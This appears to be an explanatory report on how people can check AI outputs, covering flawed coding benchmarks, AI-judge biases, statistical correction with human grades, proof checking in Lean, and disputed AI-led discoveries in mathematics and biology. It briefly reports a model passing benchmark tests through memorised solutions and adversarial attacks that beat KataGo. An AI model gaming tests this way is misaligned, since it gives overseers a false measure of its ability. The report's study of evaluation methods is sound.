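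Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model that OpenAI checked for prior exposure had some of them in its training data, so on those problems the tests rewarded memorization.

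OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed. This works well for finding tests that reject right answers but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones, like the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. We therefore can't tell from the audit how many faulty repairs had passed.

OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The website NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI has since found serious flaws in about 30% of the set's 731 public problems, again including tests that were too strict.

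### AI judges and what people decide for them

Many outputs have no answer key, so developers often use an AI judge to compare two answers or score a single one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a drawback of each method. Comparing every pair of systems requires many more judgements as the number of systems grows, since 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Scoring answers singly requires fewer judgements, but the scores may miss small differences and shift when the developer changes the judge.

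A rubric written by experts makes the judge's task more specific. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the criteria from HealthBench, the medical test described earlier, to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request, for a total of 41,180 requests. About 70% of the criteria described something the answer should contain, and the rest something it should avoid.

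People still choose the criteria, how much each one counts, which model judges and what instructions it gets. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, sets rules for choosing the judge. Two physicians graded a sample, and the team resolved their disagreements to produce reference grades. Among judges that matched these grades about equally well, the team was to prefer a model it could run itself, then the cheapest commercial one. If the judge came from the same developer as a model it was grading, the team also had to report that model's rank under a second judge.

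Yang and colleagues warn that automatic feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

### How well AI judges match people

An AI judge can't be expected to agree with experts more than experts agree with each other, so researchers usually report both levels of agreement. For HealthBench, they average two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The "met" score is high when the judge finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and marks few others. HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's grades with 60,896 grades from physicians and got an average of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* got almost the same result when it repeated the test on a sample. *JHealthBench-L* also gives a score for physicians, based on 52 of the same cases.

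*GDPval* (2025) had experts rank work from their own occupations and trained an AI judge to do the same. Each comparison took the experts over an hour. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks, but its criteria are factual, such as whether a calculated value falls within a given range. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared scores for answers to business cases. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on answers to questions about videos.

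| What the judge graded | Measure of agreement | AI judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Professional work, by comparison | Same choice | 66% | 71% |
| Business cases | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Professional work, by factual criteria | Same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Questions about videos | Cohen's kappa | 0.17–0.36 | 0.69 |

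In the first three rows, the AI judge does almost as well as another person, partly because people agree with each other so little. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) could not explain 81.8% of the variation in physicians' grades. Some of the unexplained variation may be carelessness and some may be lasting differences of opinion, but the two can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice.

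The fourth row has by far the highest agreement, because the criteria leave little to interpret. Even so, the AI judge disagreed with people on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which people disagreed with each other. The gap matters if a developer uses the judge for millions of verdicts.

An AI judge's grades may match the average of several experts' grades better than they match any one expert's. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, found that three people with a background in the subject all gave the same grade to only 3 of 20 statements. But the AI judge ranked 59 statements in much the same order as the average human grades (a rank correlation of 0.72). This is encouraging, though the samples are small.

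However, similar agreement doesn't make an AI judge interchangeable with a second expert, because one AI judge applies its own biases to every output.

### The judge's biases in numbers

AI judges tend to favour long answers and answers in a particular position. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 biases. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, averaged 35.2 on the paper's scale, with 66.0 for length and 52.8 for position. It was less susceptible to an appeal to authority (28.2) or a mention of gender (16.3). Newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several biases.

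*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly favored whichever answer came second. The size of this preference was 0.84, which in the Bradley-Terry formula would make a judge pick the second of two equally good answers about 70% of the time. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes this bias but takes twice as many queries.

The developer's instructions can also bias an automatic grader. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* describes a grader that was given a few graded examples before it started. It became more lenient when most of the examples were passes, but did not become correspondingly stricter when most were failures. A developer who adds a few examples of good answers might therefore see scores rise even though the model has not improved.

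Models also tend to rate their own outputs above those of other models, which is why *JHealthBench-L* requires a second judge.

Finally, a judge can distort the gap between models even if it favours none of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and wrongly accepts 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66% of its answers. If a better model is right 90% of the time, the judge passes 84%, so a real gap of 30 points appears as 18. The judge overrates the weaker model, which gives it more wrong answers to accept by mistake, and underrates the stronger one, which gives it more right answers to reject.

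### Correcting many AI grades with a few human ones

If people grade a random sample of the same outputs, a developer can measure how far the judge is off and correct for it. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and people then grade 200 of them:

| | People passed | People failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 145 | 20 |
| Judge failed | 8 | 27 |

On these 200 outputs, the judge passed 165 (82.5%) and people passed 153 (76.5%), so the judge's pass rate was 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from its 80% pass rate on all 10,000 outputs gives a corrected estimate of 74%.

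The human grades alone would have given 76.5%. The judge's grades improve on this by showing that the sample was slightly better than average, since the judge passed 82.5% of it but only 80% of the whole set. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, write it as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

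Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's grade and $s$ is the human grade, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail. The first average covers the many outputs that only the judge grades, and the second covers the $n$ outputs that both the judge and people grade.

The result is still uncertain because the 6 points come from only 200 outputs. In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way, compared with 6 for the human grades alone, so the ten thousand AI grades helped only a little. A weighted average of the two estimates does slightly better, and with the best weights it is never less precise than the human grades alone.

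The correction applies only to outputs like those in the sample. Suppose a developer finds that Lee and colleagues' judge overrates the weaker model by 6 points and subtracts 6 points from the stronger one too. The judge had already underrated the stronger model by 6 points, so its score falls to 78%, which is 12 points too low. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula from 1978 that uses the judge's two kinds of error separately:

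$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of outputs the judge passes, $q_1$ is the share of right answers it accepts and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. For the stronger model, this gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), which is the correct 90%. The formula works for both models as long as the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on both. A judge that favours one model's style will break that condition, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers corrected scores less reliable for comparing two models than for measuring one.

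Correction also moves the AI's grades towards the human ones, which Lee and colleagues treat as correct. If the people who grade the 200 outputs miss the ibuprofen problem, the corrected score won't reflect it either.

The correction also doesn't identify which grades are wrong. In the example, about 12% of the 8,000 outputs that the judge passed, or nearly 1,000, should have failed. A corrected average is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but a model trained on the individual grades still learns from all the mistakes.

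### Why a judge can at most double the human data

A 2025 ICLR paper by Dorner and colleagues, subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", proved that in an important case an AI judge cannot replace nearly all the human grades.

They measure a judge's value by how many times further it makes each human grade go. For any method that gives the right answer on average, this factor is at most

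$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. In the example with 200 human grades, the correlation is about 0.58, so the factor is at most 1.5. Even with unlimited AI grades, 200 human grades could do the work of only about 300.

The main result assumes that the judge's grades and the model's answers are each right at least half the time. If the grades are right no more often than the answers, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. A developer who would need 1,000 human grades without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

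An example with invented numbers helps to explain why. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and three judges each grade 900 of them correctly:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Greatest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes both errors equally | 50 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Passes no wrong answer | 0 | 100 | 1.8 |

The first judge agrees with people 90% of the time but gives the developer no information. The third is the best possible judge that makes 100 errors, yet only half of the 200 answers it fails are wrong. When a judge makes as many errors as the model, the developer can't tell the model's errors from the judge's, so people still have to check the answers.

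The table also shows that a high agreement rate can be misleading. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 95% agreement could misstate a model's score by up to 5 points in either direction. A developer could be sure of ranking two models correctly only if they differed by more than 10 points. The best models often differ by only one or two points, so being sure of their ranking would require agreement above 99%.

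One demonstration used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, but this key reversed the ranking of Claude Sonnet and two artificially improved versions of it, because a better model lost a mark whenever it was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

This limit applies most often at the frontier, where developers most need help with grading. A new model that outperforms all earlier models also outperforms every judge available before it. Using the new model as its own judge doesn't solve this, because if it grades an answer by working it out again, it will tend to repeat its mistakes and mark them correct.

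The team's experiments used models that are now old. On MMLU and on a test of chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2, and was often much lower, except when strong models judged the far weaker Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. It also rose slightly above 2 for one other weaker model when a judge gave probabilities instead of passes and fails.

The proof assumes that grading is about as hard as doing the task, but for many tasks grading is easier. If a judge makes only a quarter as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 8. Expert rubrics can help reduce the judge's errors by replacing one difficult judgement with several simple ones. In *MKA*, the AI judge agreed with people on individual criteria with a kappa of 0.91. When pass rates are similar, kappa is close to the correlation, and a correlation of 0.91 would allow a factor of nearly 6. Experts would still have to write the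 criteria and check that work meeting them was good.

Some human grading has to continue even with an excellent automatic judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for rankings based on people's preferences, which no judge can reproduce exactly because people's choices vary.

Dorner and colleagues add that their limit also applies to cheap human reviewers whose verdicts stand in for those of experts. If a crowd's majority vote is right less often than the model it is grading, then however many of those votes are collected, they can at most double the value of the experts' grades.

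## Telling a surprising discovery from a mistake

When most of a system's surprising outputs are mistakes, even a good check can approve more mistakes than discoveries. Suppose 1 in 100 surprising outputs is right, and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 surprising outputs, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The check passes 90 of the right ones and 495 of the wrong ones, so an output that passes is right in only 90 cases out of 585, or 15% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

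$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

If a second check has the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it would pass 81 of those 90 right outputs and about 25 of the 495 wrong ones. An output that passes both checks is then right 77% of the time. But if half of the 495 contain a fault that neither check can detect, an output that passes both is right only 24% of the time.

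The result also depends heavily on how many surprising outputs were right to begin with:

| Share right before any check | Share right after passing one check | After passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.7% |

When discoveries are rare, the best way to improve a check is to lower its false positive rate. In the original example, 15% of the outputs that passed the check were right. Passing every right output instead of 90% of them would raise that share only to 17%, while passing 1% of the wrong outputs instead of 5% would raise it to 48%.

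Nobody knows the starting share exactly, but developers can help outsiders estimate it by publishing their failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. On 1 August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten successes would be a good reason to take the model's next surprising proof seriously if OpenAI had tried 12 problems, but not if it had tried 10,000.

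### Three surprises and what settled them

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that Move 37 of the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About 100 moves later, the move proved decisive and AlphaGo won. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of a player choosing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gives the same figure for Move 78 of the fourth game, which helped Lee win that game.

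AlphaGo's win in this game is evidence that Move 37 was a good move, but imperfect evidence, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one without it.

The second case comes from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. This surprised doctors, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

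The rule correctly described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because nobody could inspect it for similar patterns. They chose a simpler, less accurate model instead. Caruana and colleagues later built models that show the effect of each factor as a graph, so a doctor can find a misleading effect and remove it. One of these models learned the asthma rule again from the same kind of records.

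In the third case, people could see a danger that a very strong system missed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. The attacker let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even though it played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

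Amateurs can see that the ring of stones is in danger, but KataGo remained confident of winning until shortly before it lost them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play. The researchers later tried three defences, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

In both Go cases, someone could play the game to its end and see who won. The pneumonia records also contained outcomes, but these were misleading. They showed who survived with the usual treatment, while the hospital wanted to know who would survive at home. Testing the rule on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. The doctors recognised the mistake because they knew how the hospitals had treated those patients.

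### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Reviewers judge a research proposal before there are any results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts' opinions of proposals hold up once the research has been carried out. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated ideas for research on language models as more novel than human researchers' ideas and given them higher overall scores.

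The team recruited 43 researchers, who each chose a topic and were randomly assigned an idea on it. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers did not know whether their idea came from the agent or an expert. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

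These are the average scores, out of 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas:

| | Human ideas, before | After | AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores than the human ideas, but when the team counted each idea once, those final differences could have been due to chance. The study gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, and much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

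Before the experiments, reviewers often gave an idea credit on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, almost all of them considered the actual results. They also noticed problems that had hardly come up before, such as weak comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

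Some AI proposals also included work that nobody was likely to do. One reviewer praised a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, but the researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money. A later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human ratings. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way. Removing those ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions, so the missing evaluations explain only a small part of the drop.

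An idea's score before the experiments was mostly a poor predictor of its score afterwards. For the AI ideas, early and later excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation, so picking the most exciting ideas at the start would have been a bad strategy in this sample. The sample was small, though, and all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting a model, so the results may not apply to biology or to larger projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and a newer one might generate better ideas, but reviewers would still have to guess how the experiments would turn out.

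Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a related problem in 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea as its researchers had carried it out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. In ten pairs, a judge who read only the text preferred the untested version. Letting the judge look up other research did not prevent this. Experiments often force researchers to compromise on an idea, so an untested version can look more promising.

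### Outcomes, experiments and repetition

How people can check a surprising output without relying on a reviewer's expectations depends on the field. They can look at the result of a game, whether a forecast came true, or whether a program runs. These checks are quick, but someone has to choose an outcome that matters, and it is easy to choose badly, as the flawed software tests and the pneumonia records show.

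Animal and plant cells contain thousands of hollow protein structures called vaults. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they do. In November 2026, news sites reported Anthropic's search for vaults. Claude searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found possible relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, in single-celled organisms called archaea, and in viruses that infect bacteria.

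The similarity alone did not show that these proteins could form vaults, so researchers put 44 of the candidate genes into *E. coli*. According to iXBT's *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), 15 of the genes produced protein that the team could purify, and the team confirmed with an electron microscope that 7 of those proteins formed vault-like structures. The other 29 genes gave no usable protein, so the experiment could not show whether their proteins could form vaults.

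Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Edward Marcotte, an evolutionary biochemist, considered the laboratory result the real advance, because earlier research had already pointed to such proteins in bacteria and viruses. The work was still a preprint, which other scientists had not formally reviewed.

Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result holds. It can also show why the result appeared. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment on misleading answers, they got the original pattern but also found that the model had been unable to process most of each passage. Repeating a study with the same flawed data will usually reproduce the flaw, so a good replication changes the parts of the study that might have caused the result.

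Researchers can also test a system on a question whose answer they know but have not published. Hassabis reports that Google's AI co-scientist produced the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. This is strong evidence of the system's ability only if nothing in its training data or other inputs revealed the answer.

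Some questions, like those Bowkis and colleagues raised about AI safety research, can't be settled by experiment or proof. In an essay on automating this research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests using AI first for work that people can test with experiments or formal methods. Some of that work could then improve how people check the rest.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A computer can check every step of a mathematical argument written in a precise formal language. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the author writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Whatever the author's reputation, a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier steps, previously proved results or accepted axioms.

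If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is extremely likely to follow from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Suppose someone writes this in Lean but forgets the word "positive". Zero is then allowed, and $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is a counterexample. Lean would correctly accept a disproof of the faulty statement, but that disproof would not be evidence against Fermat's theorem.

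A theorem can also start from an impossible assumption, such as "let $n$ be an even prime number greater than 2". Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion about $n$, including that $n$ equals 7, because no such number exists. A reviewer also has to check that the author has not added the difficult part as an axiom or left a gap marked for later. Lean can list the axioms and gaps that a proof depends on.

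Reading the formal statement usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof, though the definitions behind it can be long. Reading it is especially important when a system tries many problems, because badly written statements are often the easiest to prove. Suppose 40 of 4,000 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy, and a system proves all 40. Suppose it also proves 2% of the other 3,960, or 79 statements. Lean would accept all 119 proofs, but about a third would not answer the intended question.

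Formal checking also can't show that a result is new or important. In early 2026, AI systems tried ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Experts found it harder to judge whether a proof was original than whether it was correct. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said of the challenge that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent". Experts also quickly questioned several solutions that had first looked credible, and expected to need days to check the submissions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) likewise says that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

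### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For a fixed positive number $\delta$, it found arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, more than the conjecture allows when $n$ is large. Experts could examine this surprising result closely, and OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians. Nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

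On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group needed nine mathematicians, as the May result did, checking them all would take more than 3,300 expert contributions.

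This time OpenAI published the number of problems attempted. The 372 groups amount to about one for every 11 problems attempted, but this ratio is not a success rate because a group can contain several results and OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

An independent advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, and the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

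Corrections began the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from that paper. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit.

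We can't estimate how many of the 722 manuscripts are wrong from the three withdrawals (0.4%), because most had not had an independent review. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, which counts the manuscripts left after the withdrawals, says about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions.

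The results with formal proofs deserve much more confidence than the rest, as long as someone has checked their statements. Some of the most famous claims need particular care because mathematicians had not confirmed them when the International Business Times reported on the release. These include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

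Even a correct proof may be of little use if nobody can follow it. The mathematician Melissa Lee described in The Conversation how a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript about a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately if he had been reviewing it for a journal. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* summarises her account.

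Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results. The model called the result a serious hallucination and advised against citing it without a full expert audit. The model could be mistaken, so its answer does not show that the result is wrong. Two AI systems had given incompatible answers, and a mathematician would still have to read the proof or check a formal version of it.

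### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

A surprising finding can be real without being new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026) reported an unusual arrangement of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that they narrowed the search to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA near one of the enzymes. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar row. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, and Anthropic's claim of a discovery was about the repeats and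 a partner gene next to the enzyme.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. People ran the laboratory experiments. Yoon and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active and produce separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This is good evidence that the repeats do something and are not a quirk of the database, but Anthropic says the function is still unknown.

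Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologist Aaron Engelhart calls the results very interesting but preliminary, and says they don't demonstrate gene editing. To support the larger claim, researchers would have to show that the system can change DNA at a chosen place, which they can't do with more database searches.

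A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but had shared key ones with Claude, which they regularly used to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

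Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no established evidence shows Anthropic used Mestre's work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Amodei said a Stanford University team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

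The dispute also affects how much Claude's finding adds to the evidence. If Claude and Mestre's group found the same pattern separately, each finding supports the other, but if Claude learned of it from Mestre's manuscripts, its finding is not an independent check. Yoon and colleagues use records of the agents' sessions to show that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Those records can't show what Claude's training data contained, so outsiders would need to inspect Anthropic's training records to test the company's denial.

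By November, nobody had publicly settled the question, and Mestre had made a similar complaint about the research on vaults. He said he had been using Claude to develop software that models how related proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults, and he found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analysis, iXBT reports.

Researchers can protect their credit for unpublished work by depositing a dated preprint. Developers could let an independent auditor search their training data when credit is disputed. These steps would help establish who found an enzyme and whether two reports of it are independent, but neither would prove that the enzyme edits genes.

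### Teaching people what a system has found

A correct result is more useful when people can understand and apply it themselves. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself.

The team looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal signals that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that appeared more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They also kept only patterns that could be taught, which they tested by training another network on example positions and checking whether it made better choices in new ones. This removed patterns that might be real but had no clear use.

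Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. They studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations before trying new positions based on the same ideas, and all four did better than before. Some of AlphaZero's moves seemed strange at first because they gave up an immediate advantage for a longer-term plan, but the players could often work out the purpose after seeing how the game might continue.

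The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The researchers also counted a move as correct when it matched AlphaZero's choice. The study therefore shows that experts can learn to predict some of the system's surprising moves, and AlphaZero's record suggests that most of those moves were good. The same method could have taught people KataGo's mistaken treatment of encircled stones.

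People can learn from a surprising output when they can explore many examples and see what follows, as a chess player does by trying a different reply and continuing the game. This is harder in medicine, where a patient can't try both treatments for the same illness, and in abstract mathematics, where a single manuscript may give even a specialist little to experiment with.

### Rejecting the unfamiliar and trusting a reputation

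If only 1 in 100 surprising outputs is right, a reviewer who rejects all of them will be right 99% of the time but will miss every discovery. A high accuracy rate therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can recognise new ideas. A reviewer who accepts everything from a famous system will accept all its discoveries, along with 99 mistakes for each one.

The better policy depends on how much harm each error would do. An output that passes the check in the opening example is still 5.5 times as likely to be wrong as right, so acting on it makes sense only if a discovery would do more than 5.5 times as much good as a mistake would do harm. A Go player who tries an odd move in a friendly game risks little, but a hospital that sends home patients with both asthma and pneumonia could kill them.

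A system's reputation is still legitimate evidence. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 before it played Lee, so commentators had some reason to take a strange move from it more seriously than one from a beginner. If a system's record suggests that 1 in 10 of its surprising outputs is right, rather than 1 in 100, an output that passes the same check has a 67% chance of being right, rather than 15%.

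A system's track record helps in judging a surprising result only if it comes from similar cases. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record in ordinary games, but that was little evidence of how it would play in positions an attacker had chosen to exploit it. Similarly, a record of correct formal proofs is weak evidence that the same system can identify which enzyme will edit genes.

Carlsmith points out that when a colleague presents a surprising result, we often have good evidence that they were trying to do honest, careful work, because we know them or have seen how they behave. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so its output needs to be checked more thoroughly than similar work from a trusted colleague.

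Deferring to a system is more dangerous than rejecting its unfamiliar results when a mistake could be serious and hard to reverse, especially since people tend to rely too much on AI help. Rejecting those results is worse when they are easy to test, because a reviewer who refuses to check loses a discovery that little effort could have confirmed. In both situations, the reviewer can put off the decision and look for a test that would give a different result if the output were wrong.
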